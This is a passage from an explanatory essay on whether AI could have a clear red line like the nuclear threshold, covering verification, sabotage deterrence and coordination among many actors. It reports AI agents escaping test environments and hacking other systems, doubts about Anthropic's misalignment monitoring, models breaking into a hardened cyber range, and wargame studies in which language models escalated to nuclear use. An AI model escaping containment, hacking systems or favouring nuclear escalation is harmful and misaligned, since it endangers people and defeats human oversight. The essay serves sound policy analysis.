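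The CTBTO distributes its data to all its member states, so in one sense both governments had the same public signal. They could still disagree about what it meant, and each could cite the CTBTO in support. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) quoted the CTBTO's first statement as evidence that no test had occurred, while the CTBTO's second statement confirmed that something had happened at the time Yeaw gave. The treaty provides for inspections of suspected sites, which might resolve such a dispute, but only once it is in force. Nine more countries must ratify it first, including the United States and China.

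The United States has also accused Russia of very small tests. In September 2026, the US set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect muffled nuclear explosions, as The Straits Times reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). There have so far been no similar disputes about whether a nuclear weapon was used in war, because an explosion deep enough to pass for a mining blast would be useless against an enemy.

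### What outsiders can see of AI

AI development also leaves physical traces. Training a leading model takes a vast number of specialised chips, which need large buildings, cooling equipment and as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and planning documents and power contracts often show how much electricity they will use. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so their sales and factories also indicate who could be training what.

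*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses one site in this way. It estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

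Such an estimate can limit how much computing a site could have done. If Colossus 2 could complete a training run in 30 days, Horinger would need about 14 months for the same run. A government watching for a crossing of a compute threshold could therefore rule out many sites and concentrate on the rest. It would be much less certain about a capability threshold, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips.

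But outsiders can't tell from a data centre's capacity what its chips are doing. It may be training a new model, answering customers' questions or running scientific simulations, and the building looks the same from above. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, and outsiders can observe its facilities. AI's civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart.

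Once a company releases a model, anyone with access can test it, and outsiders can see when it publishes the weights. Before release, they depend mostly on what the developer tells them. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Mathematicians could then see that OpenAI had a system that was very good at mathematics, but they learned this only when OpenAI chose to publish. A company that wanted to hide such an ability could have withheld the manuscripts.

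### Accidents and tests inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI themselves also disclosed some of the most worrying events of 2026, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

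The owners of the systems that the agents broke into might have noticed something. But a break-in by an AI agent can look much like one by a human hacker, and the owner cannot see that it began in a company's test. A break-in has no distinctive signal like the double flash of a nuclear explosion. If governments had agreed that no developer may let an agent escape, they would have relied on each developer to recognise and report an escape.

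Outside testers can learn more when a developer cooperates. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The institute had hardened this one and planted no way in, yet both OpenAI models broke into it without help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

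The institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in the company's safety framework. A developer and a government tester thus agreed that a model was on the dangerous side of a line. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute also ran the models with their safeguards off, which members of the public could not have done and a rival government would be unlikely to get permission to do. When the report came out, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market since November.

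METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that even a tester with unusual access may be unsure what dangers it would have missed. Anthropic had said that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR thought this was probably right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. But it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

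When the CTBTO finds no sign of a nuclear test, that result is fairly informative, because the organisation can say how large a test must be for its network to identify it. Scientists know this threshold partly from past explosions whose size they could check. AI testers have no comparable figure for the smallest dangerous tendency they would notice. They can practise on models that researchers have deliberately made untrustworthy, but they don't know how closely a real fault would resemble the artificial ones.

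### Checking an agreement from the inside

Seismic stations can detect a large explosion in a country that refuses all cooperation, but most proposals for checking an AI agreement need the inspected country to let inspectors in or accept special equipment in its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how powerful governments that don't trust each other could check such an agreement.

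Inspectors could check where AI chips are by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. These inspections could start immediately, since they need little new technology. A more technical option is for each chip to answer signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip would need a secure digital key to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for hidden buildings, because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

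Governments might also want to check that known chips are not carrying out a forbidden training run. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the calculations and compare the results. If the register accounts for enough of the chips' hours, too few remain for a large training run. Adding up the hours is simple, but both countries must trust the computers that repeat the calculations, and the data centre's owner must trust that its secrets will not leak.

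Another method limits how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions in text sends out very little. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would check the cable to verify the limit. Scher and Thiergart consider this method especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code.

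The third check concerns tests of a finished model. A government that shows a rival reassuring test results has to prove that the results came from the model it uses. Some chips already have protected areas that run only software both sides have approved, without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Running the test there could show that the right model was tested, but not that the test was any good. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is still immature.

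They also expect interviews and whistleblower protections to help with many kinds of agreement. An engineer usually knows what a training run is for, and a photograph of the building can't show that.

The study concludes that governments could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, if they had enough political will and the inspected countries took part. But most of the technical methods would need years of development, and until then inspectors would need physical access instead. The study assumes strong political will, so it offers little evidence that governments would accept such inspections. It also uses compute thresholds as a stand-in for danger, so a country could pass every inspection and still build a dangerous model.

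### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposes a limit that would not depend on inspectors. They argue that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate every other country, or lose control of the system and endanger them all. Its rivals would therefore have a strong motive to wreck the project before it succeeded. They might hack a training run to spoil the results and, if that failed, bomb the data centre. A government that expected this would have little to gain from racing ahead.

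The three call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because it could not escape retaliation. But sabotage requires different evidence from retaliation. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, when it already knows from the explosions what happened, whereas a saboteur has to act before the superintelligence exists and so needs to know that a rival is getting close.

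The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made this his main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that rivals would probably watch chips and data centres, but a better algorithm could produce a large advance without any change they could see. Progress might also be too fast for them to notice and respond in time. Spying more aggressively to make up for this could itself provoke a conflict.

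Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that governments could watch a project from the inside. Intelligence services can break into a company's communications or recruit some of its many employees, and a huge effort to hand AI research over to AI would be hard to hide from them. Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that deterrence doesn't require perfect information or an exact point at which an attack would follow, because a government that doesn't know how far it can safely go still has a reason to be careful.

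The reply is fairly convincing about secrecy. Leading AI companies have large staffs and weaker defences than a nuclear weapons laboratory, so a major power could probably learn a lot about their work. The reply is less convincing about what a spy would conclude. Even METR, which had Anthropic's help and some of its internal data, could not tell whether AI had doubled the company's pace. A spy who stole the same files would face the same uncertainty and have less chance to ask questions.

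Such uncertainty has misled governments about nuclear programmes in both directions. Syria had been building a secret reactor for years before Israel identified it and destroyed it in 2007. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. A reactor at least has a recognisable design and few other uses. A data centre that trains a dangerous model may also serve millions of ordinary customers, so a mistaken attack would do great damage, and the victim would have good reason to deny there had been any danger.

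Leaders' beliefs about a project may therefore matter more than how advanced it really is. Karl Mueller makes this point in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, where he considers how a country could discourage attacks on its AI projects. It could protect or conceal its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by being open about its work. Concealment makes an attack less likely to succeed but gives rivals more to fear. A threat to retaliate is hard to make credible when the attack is covert hacking and the victim may not know who did it.

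Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody can tell how close anyone is. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, answers that speed is itself the danger, since competitors who hurry neglect safety and security. Openness would help on either view, but it is the hardest part of Kreps's proposal to achieve in a race. A government that believes it is a few months ahead has little reason to show its rivals what they would need to know to decide whether to attack.

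## Effects that everyone recognises

Two governments can agree that something has happened and still disagree about what it was. Within hours of the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, officials in Tokyo knew that the city had suffered a catastrophe. About sixteen hours after the explosion, President Truman announced that the bomb was atomic. Some Japanese military leaders doubted him, so the army sent investigators, including Yoshio Nishina, a physicist who had worked on a Japanese atomic bomb. They found that radiation had fogged X-ray film in a hospital, and Nishina confirmed that the bomb was atomic.

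Even the country hit by the first nuclear attack could therefore have mistaken it for something else. A new attack would be much easier to recognise, partly because of its physical effects and partly because people now know about Hiroshima.

### What a nuclear explosion does

According to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a nuclear explosion releases about 35% of its energy as heat and light, roughly like a two-second flash from an enormous sunlamp. People facing it can lose their sight for several minutes. The blast wave travels far more slowly than the light. Two kilometres from a small weapon, it would arrive about five seconds after the flash.

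The blast is less distinctive. Atomic Archive describes it as similar in kind to the blast from ordinary explosives, though usually much larger.

Gamma rays and neutrons also arrive almost at once, but nobody can see or feel them, and they reach a few kilometres at most. SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, a study by an international scientific committee, notes that anyone close enough to Hiroshima or Nagasaki to receive a lethal dose was more likely to die from the blast or the heat. Radiation sickness was still common among the survivors. Black rain also brought some radioactive debris down on both cities.

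This fallout can do harm for years, and some of that harm is visible only in statistics. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, which follows the health of the Japanese survivors, estimates that the bombs caused roughly one in ten of the solid tumours found among exposed survivors between 1958 and 1998, but doctors can't tell which ones.

Some of the harm is delayed, and fallout can carry it a long way, but it still comes from an event with a known time and place. Atomic Archive's *Basic Effects of Nuclear Weapons* explains that specialists calculate every effect from the point of detonation. In Hiroshima, investigators could find that point from the shadows left where objects had shielded walls and pavements from the scorching heat. Lines drawn back from several shadows met where the bomb had exploded.

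### Telling Beirut from a bomb

On 4 August 2020 a warehouse in the port of Beirut blew up. It held 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode. More than 200 people died. Engineers at the University of Sheffield later estimated that the explosion released as much energy as about 500 tons of TNT, and at most about 1,100, so it was larger than some nuclear weapons can produce.

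A huge white cloud rose over the city, and people online said the explosion was nuclear. Specialists rejected this within hours. Vipin Narang, who studied nuclear strategy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied to one of them that he studied nuclear weapons and that this was not one.

They could tell from the videos. Many people were already filming a fire at the warehouse, and their cameras recorded no blinding flash before the blast arrived. The smoke was reddish-brown, which is typical of ammonium nitrate. The white cloud was water vapour, which condenses in humid air behind a strong blast wave. That evening Lebanon's prime minister, Hassan Diab, announced what the warehouse had contained.

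It took longer to settle whether anyone had caused the explosion on purpose. President Trump said the same day that American generals thought it was an attack with "a bomb of some kind". His defense secretary, Mark Esper, said the next day that most people believed it was an accident. Years later, Lebanese investigators were still fighting politicians over who was to blame.

A real nuclear explosion could leave the same questions open, since its effects would not show who caused it or whether they meant to. But the effects would show that it was nuclear, which is the first fact needed to apply a rule against any nuclear use. Beirut was a fairly easy test, though, because the city was at peace and thousands of people had working phones. After a similar explosion at an ammunition depot in wartime, with communications down, a government might believe the wrong story for longer.

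### Whether the scale of the harm made the line

If people treat nuclear weapons as special because Hiroshima was so deadly, other attacks that killed as many people should have led to similar limits. The best comparison is the American fire raid on Tokyo five months earlier. The figures are estimates, and the death tolls are very uncertain.

| | Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 |
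|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that dropped bombs | about 280 | 1 |
| Area burned | about 16 square miles | about 4.4 square miles |
| Deaths | 80,000 to 100,000, mostly in one night | 70,000 to 80,000 on the first day, about 140,000 by the end of the year |

The Tokyo raid probably killed more people than the atomic bomb did on its first day, and it burned more than three times the area. But it did not create a clear line against fire-bombing, and American bombers went on to burn dozens of other Japanese cities. In 1980 governments agreed on a protocol that bans using air-dropped incendiary weapons against military targets among concentrations of civilians, but armies may still use them against military targets elsewhere.

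The number of deaths therefore can't explain the difference, but the number people expected in future might. Bombing Tokyo took about 280 aircraft and bombing Hiroshima took only one, so anyone could work out what 280 aircraft with atomic bombs might do. Hydrogen bombs later made that prospect far worse.

The enormous destruction nuclear weapons can cause probably explains much of the fear of nuclear war, but it doesn't explain why the limit also covers the smallest warheads. The timing also fits this explanation poorly. When John Foster Dulles complained about the "false distinction" in February 1953, the Soviet Union had not yet tested a hydrogen bomb and had few ways to reach American cities. Governments wanted a limit because they feared enormous destruction, and they could draw it between nuclear and conventional weapons because the two differ in kind.

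### The memory of Hiroshima

Hiroshima was also easy to remember. A single bomb exploded at a known minute, and nine days later Japan announced its surrender. Schelling quotes the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who suggested in an editorial for the fortieth anniversary that the world was witnessing a "sanctification of Hiroshima". He meant that the bombing was becoming a mystical event with the religious force of a Bible story. The demonstrations and press coverage reminded him of a major religious holiday, and he called the sanctification "one of the most hopeful developments of the nuclear era". Weinberg believed the bomb had saved both American and Japanese lives, so in his view people could revere the memory without condemning the decision to use it.

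If he was right, people everywhere picture the same event when they think about crossing the nuclear threshold, which is true of few other limits. The anniversaries may also help to make the memory common knowledge, because a ceremony shows viewers, who already know about Hiroshima, that others remember it too.

Weinberg admitted that he couldn't prove his idea, and the evidence that the memory of Hiroshima restrains people is mixed. Late in 1950 Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to urge Truman not to use nuclear weapons in Korea. Yet Schelling did not recall Americans worrying much at the time about breaking a tradition of non-use. The horror of Hiroshima was still fresh after five years, but there was not yet much of a tradition.

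*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. A majority approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. Most of these people had presumably heard of Hiroshima. Their answers had no consequences, and a president would face pressures that they did not, but the result suggests that many people can know about Hiroshima without treating nuclear weapons as forbidden.

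Schelling worried instead that the feeling Weinberg described might be confined to Western culture. Soviet conduct in Afghanistan gave him some reassurance, because it showed an inhibition that few people in the 1950s would have expected Soviet leaders to share.

### When AI is only part of the story

AI could do great harm without producing an effect as recognisable as the flash over Hiroshima. If many hospitals relied on a model that gave slightly bad advice, thousands of patients might die without any single death looking unusual. If a model helped someone design a virus, the outbreak might come months later, and the virus might show no sign that AI had been involved.

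Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks AI will be hard to control because bystanders can't see it in use. In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), she classes advanced AI as a "non-kinetic" technology, meaning one that works through information rather than physical force. She points out that aviation, chemical weapons and nuclear fission all led to binding treaties. Governments have responded to cyberattacks mainly with non-binding recommendations, and they have no international agreement on automation. In her view, leaders feel less urgency about intangible harm, especially if controls would make their country give up an advantage.

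Her examples fit this pattern only loosely. She classes autonomous weapons as kinetic, yet the agreement she lists for them is only a political declaration. She classes use of the radio spectrum as non-kinetic, but a binding treaty governs it because countries' signals would otherwise interfere with each other. Automation is also so useful that governments might have refused to limit it however visible the harm was. The intangibility of the harm is therefore probably one of several obstacles to agreement.

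The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows how people can agree about the damage and disagree about the part AI played. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

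In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the security executive Ori Segal thought the AI tool was the only new element in the hack. Segal points out that the tool belonged to Binance, not the hackers, and argues that the other steps needed no AI. The FBI had also blamed the same hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, which supports Segal's view.

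Suppose governments had agreed beforehand to punish any state that used AI in a major cyberattack. Some would say North Korea had crossed the line by hijacking the tool. Others would call it an ordinary theft from a company that had secured its software badly. They could accept the same facts, including the amount stolen, and still disagree, because people carried out most of the attack and the rule would set no threshold for how much AI use counted.

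### Whether an AI disaster could be another Hiroshima

Some people expect governments to agree on firm limits for AI only after a disaster. The best argument for this is that shocking events change what governments will consider. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe find that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, an idea that would have seemed naive in normal times. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this openness partly to the spectacular impact of the bomb.

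A disaster can have this effect without being as simple as Hiroshima. Most of the harm from the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 was delayed and spread over a wide area, and estimates of the deaths still differ enormously. Yet within five months governments had adopted a treaty that requires countries to report such accidents. The harm from an AI disaster could be easier to trace to its cause than Chernobyl's cancers. If an AI agent shut down a power grid and people died, the developer might have a record of every command the agent had given.

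But the nuclear threshold also depended on years in which governments could have used nuclear weapons and chose not to. The limit grew informally because the plan for international control failed. Hatz cites research that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Governments could abstain because they had no everyday need for nuclear explosions. After an AI disaster, companies and governments would still be using AI for ordinary work, so they could build a record of abstaining only if people first agreed on a narrower act to avoid.

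The second argument is stronger against a general AI line than against a specific one. If an agent with control of a power grid caused the disaster, "no AI agents in control of power grids" would be a natural rule, and each year without a breach would strengthen it. A disaster like the Binance theft would not suggest such a rule, because people would disagree about which step had mattered. An AI disaster could therefore have the effect Hiroshima had only if it made one kind of act stand out, and there is no guarantee that it would.

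### How AI models treated the nuclear threshold

If the memory of Hiroshima and the feelings attached to it help to hold the nuclear threshold in place, a decision-maker without those feelings might treat the threshold differently. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all.

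In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then declared an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the declared intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models received a description of each action but not its position on Payne's numerical scale.

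In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. Full-scale nuclear war happened in only three games. Payne concludes that the models treated "total annihilation", not "first nuclear use", as the critical line. He reports that all three models still regarded the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as different in kind, but mostly discussed it as a useful way to put pressure on the enemy. None ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

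The game gave the models reasons to escalate. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and the rules listed no penalty for killing civilians. In one scenario, the players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

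Accidents distorted the results too. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, never a milder one. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that this rule caused two of the three full-scale wars, and that GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action in both. This weakens any claim that the models were willing to destroy everything, but it fits Payne's view that they tried to stop short of that.

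The 95% figure may also be too high. It appears to count every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on the scale, and two of the higher actions were threats. In one game Claude chose to threaten the enemy's cities and described this as "staying below actual nuclear use".

A much larger test had very different results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, in up to 22% of answers. GPT-5.2 was tested in both experiments, so differences between models can't fully explain the results. But the benchmark's models answered single multiple-choice questions, while Payne's competed over many turns.

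The goal an AI player is given may matter a great deal. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a few games in which AI players set their own goals and found ways out of the crisis. When the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson caution that so few games can't show which feature of the design was responsible. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation, that models learn from books about nuclear strategy, which contain much more about threats than about accepting defeat.

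Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. In his account of the study, which Common Dreams quoted, he wrote that they showed "little sense of horror or revulsion" when they considered all-out nuclear war. But much of what people know about Hiroshima comes from words, and models learn from those words too.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) suggests that language models pick up some of the restraint in human writing. Touchent asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an enemy that could not retaliate. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of its English answers and 17% of its Japanese ones. In a separate test, with the model's side already winning, telling the model in English to reason in Japanese cut launches from 93% to 37%. Its Japanese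 reasoning often mentioned civilian deaths and moral duty, neither of which was in the prompt.

There is little evidence that Japan's memory of the bomb explains this. The Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning. French also cut Claude Sonnet's launches to zero when its side was already winning, though it made almost no difference when the sides were even. Five of the nine models recommended a launch most of the time in every language.

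These experiments separate recognising a line from being unwilling to cross it, which usually go together in people. Payne's models recognised the nuclear threshold from its description alone, as Schelling's theory would predict. But each game began without a history of non-use, and the models had little reason to expect the other side to hold back. Their behaviour doesn't refute the theory, which requires that expectation as well as a clear line, but it does suggest that a clear line alone restrains very little.

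Payne also considers the possibility that people might hold to the line less firmly than eighty years of non-use suggest, because no nuclear power has yet faced the kind of desperate defeat that he gave his models. He told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that no one is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. A leader who would never have thought of using a small nuclear weapon might then find it on a list of reasonable options.

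## A few states against many companies

Only nine governments can order a nuclear explosion, while many companies build, adapt or sell AI models. A limit is easier to keep in a small group, because fewer parties can break it and there are fewer conflicting interests. A line in AI has this advantage if it forbids something very few companies can do, such as training the strongest models, but not if it forbids misusing weaker models, which almost anyone can do.

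### Why so few governments can cross the nuclear threshold

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the material for its core. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and bomb designers usually want around 90%. The two main kinds of uranium atom behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by about 1%, so separating them takes a large plant, typically with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

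The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Producing even that much takes an industry. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, made the nerve gas it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also looked for uranium in Australia but never came close to building a bomb.

Many governments could have built nuclear weapons but did not. The plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* quotes a 1957 CIA report warning that a country with fairly large civilian reactors and processing plants would need little further investment to start a weapons programme. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Expense, alliances, treaties and pressure from the superpowers kept the number much lower.

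The table leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on their territory for a few years after 1991 but did not control their use. Some dates are approximate because Israel, South Africa and Pakistan built their weapons in secret.

| Date | Change | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | 1 |
| 1949 | Soviet Union | 2 |
| 1952 | Britain | 3 |
| 1960 | France | 4 |
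| 1964 | China | 5 |
| About 1967 | Israel, which has never confirmed it | 6 |
| 1974 | India tests a device that it calls peaceful | 7 |
| 1980s | South Africa and Pakistan | 9 |
| By 1991 | South Africa dismantles its weapons | 8 |
| 2006 | North Korea | 9 |

Nine states still have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86% of them American or Russian.

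Within each state, very few people have the authority to use nuclear weapons. Wellerstein (2020) finds that practically every nuclear-armed state appears to give this authority to a single head of state. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the American president can ask military advisers for their opinion, but they must then pass on and carry out the order. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues, however, that some other nuclear states have safer chains of command, and Pakistan formally leaves the decision to a committee of ministers and military chiefs.

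Physics kept the number of nuclear states low, but governments had to work to limit how many people could decide to use the weapons. During the Cold War, more people were physically able to fire a nuclear weapon than had permission to. President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission, in case an attack cut them off from Washington. In October 1962, American ships harassed a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts, its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. The United States began fitting weapons with coded locks in the 1960s.

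Companies also help make nuclear weapons, and contractors run the American weapons laboratories. But the government owns the warheads, and no contractor can decide to use one.

### How numbers affect a limit

An illustrative calculation shows why the number of actors matters. Suppose each actor has a 2% chance of crossing a line in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that a single actor holds back is 98%, so the chance that all n of them do is

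0.98ⁿ.

If each actor independently has a 2% chance of crossing the line in a given year, the chance that none of them does is about 83% with 9 actors and about 13% with 100. For 100 actors to do as well as 9, each one's yearly chance would have to be only 0.18%, about one-eleventh as high.

The 2% is far too high for nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states have gone a combined total of more than 500 years without using one in war. At 2% a year, the odds of such a record would be below one in 20,000. But Bunn points out that small risks add up. A one in a thousand chance of nuclear war each year would become almost one in ten over a century.

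The table gives the chance that nobody crosses the line, under three invented assumptions.

| Each actor's chance of crossing | 9 actors, one year | 100 actors, one year | 9 actors, ten years | 100 actors, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year, independently | 83% | 13% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% a year, independently | 99% | 90% | 91% | 37% |
| 2% a year on average, mostly in shared crises | 88% | 55% | 29% | 0.2% |

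The last row drops the unrealistic assumption that actors cross the line independently, since a war or a technical breakthrough may tempt many of them at once. In this row, one year in ten is a crisis, and each actor has a 15.5% chance of crossing in a crisis year and a 0.5% chance in any other year. The average is still 2%, but the breaches are concentrated in crisis years, so more years pass without any. However, about 15 of the 100 actors would cross in a crisis.

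Imitation doesn't change the chance that nobody crosses the line, because actors have nothing to copy until one of them does. But it may turn one breach into many. Bunn raises this worry about nuclear war, asking whether other nuclear powers would join in or stay out.

A low average risk can also hide one reckless company. If 99 companies would never publish a dangerous model and one has a 50% chance of doing so, the average risk is only 0.5%, but the chance that at least one company publishes is 50%. A larger group is more likely to include such a company.

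Trust is also harder when more parties are involved. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of research on how people reason in games, quotes an example from the economist Lawrence Summers. Each investor has put $10 into a business and can withdraw at no cost. Those who stay earn $1 each if the business remains solvent, but if even one investor withdraws, it fails and they lose their $10.

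An investor should stay only if the chance that everyone else stays is above 10/11, or about 91%. That means being 91% sure of the other investor if there is only one, but 99.9% sure of each if there are 99 who decide independently. Summers expected most investors to withdraw, even though everyone would be better off if they all stayed.

Summers thought staying would be much more robust if the business could survive losing up to a third of its investors. Similarly, a limit with many parties has a better chance of holding if it can survive a few breaches. An AI company that fears losing its market to any single rival that goes ahead is closer to Summers's first case.

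### When the parties want slightly different limits

Even two parties can fail to coordinate if they want different things. In Schelling's New York problem, neither person cares where they meet. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested what happens when each side has a slight preference.

In one experiment, people imagined playing a game with a student at the University of Chicago. Without talking, each player had to choose between the Sears Tower, then the tallest building in the United States, and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. Each would get $100 if both chose the same building, and nothing otherwise. Ninety percent chose the Sears Tower.

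In another version, meeting at the Sears Tower paid Player 1 $100 and Player 2 $101, and meeting at the AT&T Building paid the reverse. The share choosing the Sears Tower fell to 61% among those playing as Player 1 and 58% among those playing as Player 2. When the difference was $10, about half chose the Sears Tower. At these rates, two randomly paired players would meet 82% of the time with equal payoffs, 52% with a one-dollar difference and 50% with a ten-dollar difference, which is how often they would meet if they chose by tossing coins.

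That game was unpaid, so the researchers also ran a paid one with students in a class. Players chose between X and Y, and X stood out more. In the unequal versions, Player 2 earned more if both chose X, and Player 1 earned more if both chose Y.

| Payoffs if the players match | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 for one, $5 for the other | 78% | 28% | 38% |
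| $6 for one, $5 for the other | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $10 for one, $5 for the other | 36% | 60% | 47% |

With a difference of ten cents, the players matched less often than they would have by chance, because most of them chose the option that the other player preferred. When the difference was a dollar or more, most chose their own favourite, which also led to mismatches.

Crawford and colleagues explain this reversal by supposing that many players expect the other player to lean slightly towards the option that other player prefers. Suppose Player 1 thinks there is a 52% chance that Player 2 will choose X. With a ten-cent difference, X is worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 to Player 1 and Y is worth 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45, so Player 1 chooses X. With a one-dollar difference, Y is worth 0.48 × $6 = $2.88, so Player 1 switches to Y. Player 2 reasons the same way, with X and Y swapped.

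Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes improved coordination when the payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) found that making the obvious option stand out more helped in some games with conflicting interests but not in others.

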